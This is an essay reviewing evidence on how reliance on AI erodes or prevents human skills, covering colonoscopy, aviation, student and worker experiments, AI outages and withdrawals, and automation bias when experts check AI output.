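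*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, gives a more worrying interpretation of the same data. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software than with it, and the cancer rate was more than twice as high without it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate could hold steady while doctors find fewer of the growths that matter most. However, cancers tend to be larger and harder to overlook than small adenomas, so such a wide gap may partly reflect differences between the patients that the matching did not remove. Either way, the problem occurs while the software is running, so it is more a reason to doubt the adenoma detection rate as a measure than a sign that doctors had lost their unaided skill.

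### Which parts of a skill fade?

Budzyń and colleagues compare their result with research on airline pilots, who have worked with automation for much longer than colonoscopists have. A colonoscopist's detection rate reduces a complicated skill to one number, whereas flight simulators let researchers test the parts of a pilot's skill separately.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed.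 Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks. This fits Bainbridge's concern that operators who only watch a process lose their mental picture of what it is doing.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that pilots' manual handling of the aircraft suffers too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach to landing by hand and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Long-haul pilots get less practice partly because their flights are so long, so the result is evidence about disuse in general, not only about automation.

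The two studies can both be right. A pilot can lose accuracy that shows up in precise measurements of the flight path and still pass an instructor's assessment. Flying a slightly inaccurate approach is also less serious than not knowing where the aircraft is. A general test of competence may therefore miss the particular skill that has faded. In colonoscopy, the doctor still steers the camera and removes the polyps when the software is on, so those skills get as much practice as before. The software helps search the bowel wall, so that skill is the most likely to suffer.

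There is good evidence that experts' skills fade with disuse, but whether detection software has this effect on colonoscopists remains unsettled. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that some experienced doctors search a little less well without the software while they are used to having it. The Norwegian and Japanese studies make a large, lasting loss look unlikely, though both could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Three months or even three years is also short compared with a career, and nobody has measured how 20 years of using the software affects a doctor's skill.

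### Learning with the answers at hand

In experiments with learners, researchers can choose at random who gets the AI, which was not possible in the colonoscopy studies. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice, some pupils had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 that simply answered their questions. Others had a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints without revealing the solution, and a third group had only their usual materials.

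The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice marks by 48%, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The hints largely prevented this harm, but pupils who received them did no better on the exam than those who had never had a chatbot, despite their much higher practice marks.

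Working adults can also fail to learn when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers tasks using a programming library that was new to them. In a quiz afterwards, those allowed an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who worked without one averaged 67%. The sample is small, and an immediate quiz does not show what people would remember a month later. But these participants already knew how to program, so the result is a reason not to classify people permanently as experts or learners. An experienced engineer still has to learn each new library, and can keep their old skills while failing to pick up new ones.

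*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments that also tested whether people give up sooner. In the first, 354 American adults worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had a sidebar with GPT-5, another language model, which already had the right answers. They then lost access without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer.

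Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in that comparison. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining control group may have been better at math.

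The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on easy fractions before anyone had AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed when the AI group lost its chatbot. Among the 585 people who remained after exclusions, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. That six-point gap was down from 17 but still statistically significant. The AI group again skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but chance could explain that difference. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again did worse and gave up more often once it was gone.

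People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments don't show the kind of deskilling that worries colonoscopists. A simpler explanation for the results is that the control group had just practised similar problems and most of the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues argue that the AI also leads people to expect immediate answers, which would explain why they skipped problems. Their first experiment supports this better than their second. Participants earned the same whether or not they tried, so the skip rates may overstate how readily people would give up on something that mattered to them.

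How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had performed similarly on the first test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were already worse at fractions.

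Even so, people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which also worked unaided, solved 77%. Those 37 were probably more determined or more able in ways that three easy questions did not reveal. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it assigned hints to pupils at random.

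Outside experiments, it is hard to tell from people's work whether they use AI to support their practice or to replace it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that programmers who use AI in these two ways can produce the same program but differ in what they can do alone. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not enforce any ban on AI, and checked which of them reached two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. Yao had to infer how people used AI from their practice records, so other differences between them could also have affected who qualified.

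AI can teach people something even when teaching is not its purpose. Yao cites research on call-centre workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. When the assistant was down, they still worked faster than they had before they had it. They had evidently learned something they could use on their own, though speed is not the same as understanding. A suggested reply also differs from the answer to a fraction problem, because the worker sees how the customer reacts to it.

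The evidence that AI can stop learners from acquiring a skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts lose one. Several randomised experiments support the first claim, and the harm is most likely when the AI supplies the answer that the learner was supposed to work out. The main uncertainty is how long the harm lasts. Liu and colleagues cite one study, Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework, but most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the data companies and researchers collect about AI adoption will not easily fill this gap, because it mostly covers how people use skills they already have, with much less on whether newcomers are gaining them.

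The colonoscopy studies can't fill this gap either. All the Polish doctors were veterans, the Norwegian ones had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and Okumura and colleagues left out examinations by novices. Every doctor had therefore already learned at least the basics of searching a bowel. Even a firm finding that none of them lost skill would not show that a trainee who uses the software from the first day will acquire it.

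## What happens when the AI is not there?

A doctor who searches less well without detection software, or who never learned to search without it, can work normally while the software is running and accurate, but has trouble when it is unavailable. Why it is unavailable largely determines how long the doctor has to work without it and whether anyone gives a warning.

### From minutes to months

The most familiar reason for an AI being unavailable is a short outage, and several technology outages came close together in November 2026. According to an Associated Press story that KSL published as *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a fault at Microsoft on 11 November interrupted email, Teams meetings and the AI assistant Copilot worldwide. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration kept planes across the United States from taking off for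 more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day the National Security Agency lost an internal network during routine maintenance. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an earlier version of the story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

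Cyberattacks can last much longer. On 14 May 2021 criminals attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), with ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. The HSE switched off all its computer systems. Staff lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but it took the HSE until 21 September to decrypt all its servers and restore nearly all its applications, according to *Conti Cyber Attack on the HSE* (2021), a review by the consultancy PwC.

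Irish radiologists could still read scans during the four months it took the health service to recover from the 2021 ransomware attack, because they had never stopped reading them by eye. A hospital that relied on AI for the first reading would have lost that reading too. But skill is little help without the patient's earlier scans, so a hospital preparing for an attack also needs paper forms and a way to move images around.

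A government can also take away an AI system that is working. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Fable 5 came back nineteen days later, on 1 July.

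Most customers probably got through this without much trouble. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Fable 5 had been public only since 9 June, as Gold (2026) notes in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. Three days is too short a time to lose a skill. Mythos 5 is a harder case because many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. When the US lifted its order, it limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, so those governments presumably had to manage without it for longer.

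Some withdrawals have no end date. In March 2026 the administration sought to bar every federal agency and contractor from using Claude, according to *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026), an opinion piece by a lawyer who had backed Anthropic in court. Customers also cannot easily judge the risk of another withdrawal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration has not published its framework for reviewing AI models, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

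Finally, some places never had the AI, such as a ship with no connection, a rural clinic without the software or an examination hall that forbids it. People there may have to work without it for years, but they usually know this beforehand. A doctor who is about to move to a clinic without detection software has time to practise.

### How many hours, and can the work wait?

Suppliers often describe reliability as availability, the percentage of the time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 of them and one with 99.9% for about 9. The percentage doesn't show whether those 44 hours were a single weekend outage or more than 500 five-minute interruptions. It is also a poor guide to rare, long outages. A 19-day outage lasts 456 hours, as much downtime as a service with 99.9% availability would have in 52 years.

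Even a long absence does little harm if the work can wait or something else can do it. Sparrow and Hatherley suggest asking how likely the AI is to fail and for how long, how important and how urgent the procedure is, and what alternatives exist if doctors have lost the skill. For ordinary outages, a rough formula combines most of these questions:

cases in trouble per year = *N* × (1 − *A*) × *w* × *s*

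*N* is the number of cases a year, *A* is the AI's availability, *w* is the share of cases that can't wait for the AI to return, and *s* is the share of those with no substitute. Each case in trouble is then weighted by its importance.

An imaginary hospital sends 20 scans a day, or 7,300 a year, to an AI system that is available 99.5% of the time. About 37 scans a year will arrive during an outage. If one in ten of those can't wait, and another hospital can read three-quarters of the urgent ones, the department's own doctors will have to read about one scan a year without the AI. That is a weak reason for every doctor in the department to keep practising reading scans unaided.

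In a nineteen-day outage, the hospital would have 380 scans to read, and hardly any of them could wait until it ended, as they might in a shorter one. Even if the other hospital could still take three-quarters, about 95 would remain. One such outage every 20 years would leave an average of nearly five scans a year, several times as many as the ordinary outages leave. A department that plans only for the outages it sees every month may therefore be preparing for the smaller part of its risk.

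At the other extreme, some work can't wait even a minute. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots had to fly the aircraft at once. The ground stop in November 2026 was expensive, but planes that hadn't taken off could wait safely for four hours, while those already in the air still had to land.

Sparrow and Hatherley expect the loss of skill in later generations of doctors to matter less over time, because the AI will probably fail less often. That is plausible for technical faults, but better engineering cannot prevent a government from ordering a system's withdrawal. The more useful a system becomes, the more work stops when somebody withdraws it.

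### An accounting firm loses its software

The clearest evidence of what people discover when a tool goes away for good comes from a firm that used ordinary rule-based software, not AI. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They interviewed 13 of its staff, some several times, and three outsiders.

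A few of the firm's accountants tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. These lose value over the years, and accountants record the loss as depreciation. In that country the tax rules and the accounting rules can give different amounts. If a machine loses €10,000 in a company's accounts but only €8,000 for tax, somebody has to track the €2,000 difference. Otherwise the differences build up each year and become hard to trace.

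Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program calculated the depreciation and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It was very reliable, and its makers updated it whenever the law changed. It could also show how it had reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. One of them went on outside courses and taught the others what had changed, but the firm never tested whether they had learned it. Another recalled not paying attention during these sessions because the software already applied the rules.

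In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had taken the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. The old program had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing.

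The accountants had a chance to prevent this. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, describes how they asked for certain features in the new system but couldn't list everything the old one did. One of them remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out. This was the missing step, which went undone for two years.

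To reconstruct the figures, the firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the old program. One accountant said that the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions, and that a client had asked how it could trust the firm's numbers. Meanwhile the accountants read up on the law, worked out the old program's methods from its results and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

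This evidence comes mostly from people's memories, because nobody tested the accountants before or after. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems. One of them had never done the work by hand, so she is a case of never-skilling. The 2018 paper also puts the firm's use of the program at more than a decade, and *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) repeats that figure, but the fuller 2023 study dates it from 2008 to 2015.

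Relying on the program may still have been a good decision. The accounting manager still thought it highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). The program had saved seven years of tedious work, and tax reports, unlike patients, can usually wait for a consultant. The firm's clearest mistake was to remove the program without finding out what it did. A written list of its steps would have taken little effort and would not have required everyone to keep practising them, although nobody could write such a list for a tool as broad as a language model.

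The firm was also lucky that it could buy the skill back. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that a whole profession can lose a skill. Here the consultants still knew how to do the task, and so did the head of the accountants' own unit. If every firm had relied on the same program and its makers had gone out of business, there might have been nobody left who knew how.

### A second AI or a trained person?

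An organisation could pay for a second AI instead of keeping its staff in practice. If two services each have 99.5% availability and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes, which is probably less time than a rota of trained staff would leave uncovered.

The services may fail together. If one in ten of the first service's outages also takes down the second, both will be down for more than four hours a year, about 20 times as long as if they failed independently. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would hardly help.

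Such shared weaknesses are common. Mint's *How AWS-style cloud outages could hamper the AI march* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together meet more than 60% of the world's demand for cloud computing, so two AI suppliers may well depend on the same data centres. A fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 disrupted thousands of websites and apps. A few weeks later, according to The Week's *Blackouts*, a single faulty file brought down Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and routes their traffic. The failure also took down ChatGPT and Downdetector, a site that tracks outages.

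One government can also restrict competing suppliers at the same time. On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the Trump administration it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted users (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). GPT-5.6 was new, so nobody depended on it yet, but customers looking to replace Fable 5 had one fewer option.

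A second system is also expensive. Sparrow and Hatherley explain that much of the cost of medical AI lies in connecting it to a hospital's records and routines. The hospital would have to pay that cost twice, leaving less money to treat patients. They add that there may be no good second system to buy, because the AI with the most users gets the most data and may outperform its rivals.

Trained people can still work when a cloud service fails or a supplier cuts off access, but there have to be enough of them. If AI allows two radiologists to do the work of four, the hospital may employ only two, and in a long outage they can do only half the work, however skilled they are. Some tasks have no human fallback. If a government has used Mythos to search more code than its own engineers could ever read, those engineers can't take over the search, even if they keep up their skills.

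A third option is to run a smaller AI model on the organisation's own computers. It may be less capable, but it needs no outside connection. The table compares the three options.

| Cause of the absence | Second AI supplier | Model on own computers | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault at one AI supplier | Works | Works | Work |
| Fault at a cloud company that both suppliers use | Fails | Works | Work |
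| Government order | Works unless the order covers both | Usually works | Work |
| Ransomware in the organisation's own network | Probably out of reach | Probably fails | Work, but perhaps without records |
| No connection | Fails | Works while there is power | Work |

For short and frequent outages, a second AI is usually the better backup because it is available immediately and needs no practice. The case for human skill is strongest when an attack or a lost connection would disable every AI system and the work couldn't wait.

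### Why the US Navy went back to the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation once the Global Positioning System (GPS) had made it seem unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015. Before satellite navigation, a ship's navigator used a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, and worked out the ship's position from several such angles and the exact time. Ryan Rogers, an officer in the academy's navigation department, told the *Capital Gazette*, a local newspaper, that the Navy had stopped navigating by the stars because computers were so good, and that this had left it without a backup.

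An enemy would probably interfere with GPS when the ship needs it badly, so the satellites' availability in peacetime is a poor guide to the risk. A second satellite system would help with some faults, but an enemy could interfere with both at once. A sextant needs a clear sky but no signal or electricity. It gives a position to within a mile or two, which is good enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour. GPS is accurate to within a few metres. The academy began with only a few hours of teaching.

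The simplest way to interfere with GPS is to jam it by drowning out the satellites' weak signals with radio noise. The receiver loses its position and normally sounds an alarm, so the crew know they need another method. An attacker can also spoof GPS by sending signals that imitate the real ones. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried this on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. Their signals made the yacht appear to be drifting off course. The crew corrected for the false drift and so steered onto a new course, but no alarm sounded and the display showed the yacht moving in a straight line.

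Some false GPS signals are easier to spot than others. In 2017, receivers on several ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport well inland. A navigator with a sextant could also have caught a subtler error, provided it was larger than a mile or two, but would have had to take a sighting even though GPS seemed to be working normally.

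## Can people catch an AI's mistakes, and does their own skill help?

The crew of the spoofed yacht had working instruments and plausible readings, so they had no reason to look for a fault. AI systems also often make mistakes during ordinary work without any warning. Whether a person's own skill helps them catch a mistake depends first on the kind of mistake.

Some errors are obvious to anyone. If an AI-drafted hospital letter describes an elderly man as pregnant, he can correct it. Other errors are visible only to someone who knows the work. Software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, may mark a harmless loop in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. A specialist can recognise the loop, but the patient can't.

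There are also errors that even experts can't detect from the output alone. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A good doctor could overrule a particular alert, but doctors saw one patient at a time and couldn't tell from a single alert how often the model failed.

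People's own skill helps them catch only the errors that take expertise to see. An untrained reader who is paying attention can also notice an error such as a pregnant man, though about four in ten calculator users did not react to a grandmother aged 114. An expert has no advantage over a beginner when nothing in the output reveals the error. Catching errors also depends heavily on what else the checker can look at. An accountant who has only an AI's summary of a company's results can't tell that one revenue figure is wrong, but a clerk with the original accounts can find out without knowing any accounting.

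### Wrong advice at three levels of experience

To test whether expertise helps, researchers mix wrong advice in with right advice and count how often people follow it. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

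In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Correct rating after right advice (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct rating after wrong advice (Dratsch and colleagues) | Normal vessel rated certainly clear, without AI (Kim and colleagues) | Same vessel, with a false AI mark (Kim and colleagues) |
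|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammography experiment, experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, although they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital could easily overlook this benefit of experience. Based on these figures, if the AI were wrong once in a hundred cases, the most experienced radiologists would be less than three percentage points more accurate overall than the least experienced, and most of that gap would come from cases in which the AI was right.

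The experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with having no AI, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided. Sánchez adds that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

Kim and colleagues measured unaided performance, and their very experienced readers were not swayed at all. That may be because a reader can inspect a marked vessel, whereas a suggested rating for a whole mammogram doesn't point to anything specific to check. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience. The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the software.

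Both studies compared readers with more and less experience, and neither tested people who had lost a skill. Experienced readers may also find it easier to disagree with a machine because they are senior. The results make it likely, but don't prove, that a radiologist who kept in practice would resist wrong advice better than one who did not.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from AI mistakes in other fields either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, some of them experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites an experiment in which some physicians were told that wrong advice came from an AI and others that the same advice came from a human expert. The advice harmed both groups' accuracy about equally.

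### Training, warnings and feedback

A 20-hour course in AI literacy was not enough to protect physicians from wrong AI advice in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed the course before they worked through six written cases, for which they could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who had received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly less well. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

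A similar trial in 2026 found that physicians did better when they were shown how accurate the AI was likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light showing the recommendation's likely accuracy, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

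The physicians may already have had the knowledge they needed and lacked only a reason to use it on a particular case, since the traffic light added no medical knowledge. If so, a retained skill is more useful when something shows people where to apply it. But the light would not warn them of an error that all the models shared. A warning is also more useful when half the recommendations are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

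In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users learn for themselves how far to trust a system, using two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The questions were so misleading that students in a preliminary study answered only 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered 30 of them, discussed five with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered those five again.

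When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The participants knew too little about these questions to judge the arguments on their merits, so they had to rely on the assistant's track record, which they could do only if somebody told them what it was. Someone who never learned a skill is in roughly the same position when using AI for it.

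Many professionals rarely get such feedback. A radiologist who misses a small cancer may not learn of it for years, or may never learn of it. Feedback may also determine whether an AI's explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies of people working with AI. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone in studies that gave people explanations and told them how their decisions turned out, but tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when studies gave explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback directly would be stronger evidence.

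Even people who notice a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel (2026)*, experts checked an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

### What the AI leaves out

In the aneurysm study, readers could at least inspect the software's false marks. They worried less about aneurysms the software might have missed, and many told Kim and colleagues they assumed the manufacturer had designed it to miss very few.

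An AI's misses may be the greater danger. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and then the same cases with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

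The same readers became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share they cleared rose from 21% to 39%. If they had blindly followed the AI, that share would have fallen. Perhaps the readers became less willing to recall anyone for more tests once they had AI support, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers.

The readers' eye movements also changed slightly. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection, so some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it. The researchers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that correct suggestions did not change how the readers looked at the images.

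The study had only ten readers, and the AI missed cancers much more often in this set of cases than it would in a clinic. Everyone also read the cases without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. Another eye-tracking study, announced in a press release by the radiologists' society RSNA (2025), found that AI support improved cancer detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible because drawing attention to the marked areas helps when the cancer is in one of them.

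AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib's team wants manufacturers to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. One way is to lower the level of suspicion at which the software marks an area, so that a skilled person can check some of what it would otherwise have missed. But checking more marks takes time. Readers in the study spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A lower threshold may also suit experts better than beginners, whom false marks misled most easily in the aneurysm study.

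An AI can also narrow what people think to look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers listing the hazards of a robot that will care for elderly people at home. An AI's draft might focus on mechanical failures and collisions and miss the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. Engineers who start from that draft may check every item thoroughly without asking what is missing.

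Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer searched just as well after reading the AI's list, they would find 85% of the 35% that the AI missed, and the total would be

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95

Siddique argues that four effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding a missing hazard, and multiplies that chance by a factor for each of them:

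- 0.8, because the draft frames which hazards seem relevant
- 0.3, because most of the effort goes into verifying what is already listed
- 0.7, because engineers doubt and drop some findings that the AI didn't make
- 0.6, because managers allow less time once a draft takes minutes

Together these cut the engineer's chance to about a tenth of normal, and the total falls to 68%, well below what the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, the total is 90% by the same kind of calculation.

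The four factors are illustrative guesses, and at least one seems too harsh. Cutting the time for an independent search by 70% probably doesn't cut the findings by 70%, because people tend to find the most obvious hazards first. As a rough comparison, the mammogram readers kept a little over half of their unaided detection rate on cancers the AI had missed (39% against 71%). Without the factor for time pressure, Siddique's other three factors would have left them with 17% of that rate. Putting the readers' figure into the formula gives a total of 81%, so the engineer would still do slightly better alone but would lose much less by using the AI.

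The result depends heavily on how good the AI is. With Siddique's factors, reviewing the AI's list beats working without it only if the AI finds more than about 84% of the hazards. (Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula.) Many systems may pass that threshold, in which case starting from the AI's list would be an improvement even with distracted reviewers. Reviewers would still find more by working independently first, provided somebody kept the skill to do it.

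AI systems also have trouble detecting missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

### When checking makes the results worse

Keeping human checkers improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its results are effect sizes like those in the calculator studies, with positive numbers favouring the combination. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.23).

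When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (effect size −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one research team. People identified birds correctly in 81% of images and the AI in 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is some of the best evidence that a person's own skill makes them a better checker, though it also suggests that a checker with too little skill lowers accuracy.

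Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The better of the two is a demanding standard, because organisations don't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

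A short calculation shows why good AI is hard to improve on. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A checker overrides a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Overriding a wrong answer removes an error and overriding a right one creates an error, so the checker reduces the total only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The experts who checked the teaching assessments disagreed with 44% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. At those rates, overriding the AI at every disagreement would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 18% of cases. If it was wrong in 5 cases out of 100, checkers would correct about two errors and introduce nine or ten. If it was wrong in 1 case out of 100, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to reduce errors.

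A checker's skill can therefore stay the same and become inadequate because the AI has improved. But a checker who disagrees with the AI can take a second look or ask a colleague instead of overriding it. This takes time but may resolve most false alarms. The formula also counts all errors equally, though a missed cancer may do as much harm as several unnecessary recalls.

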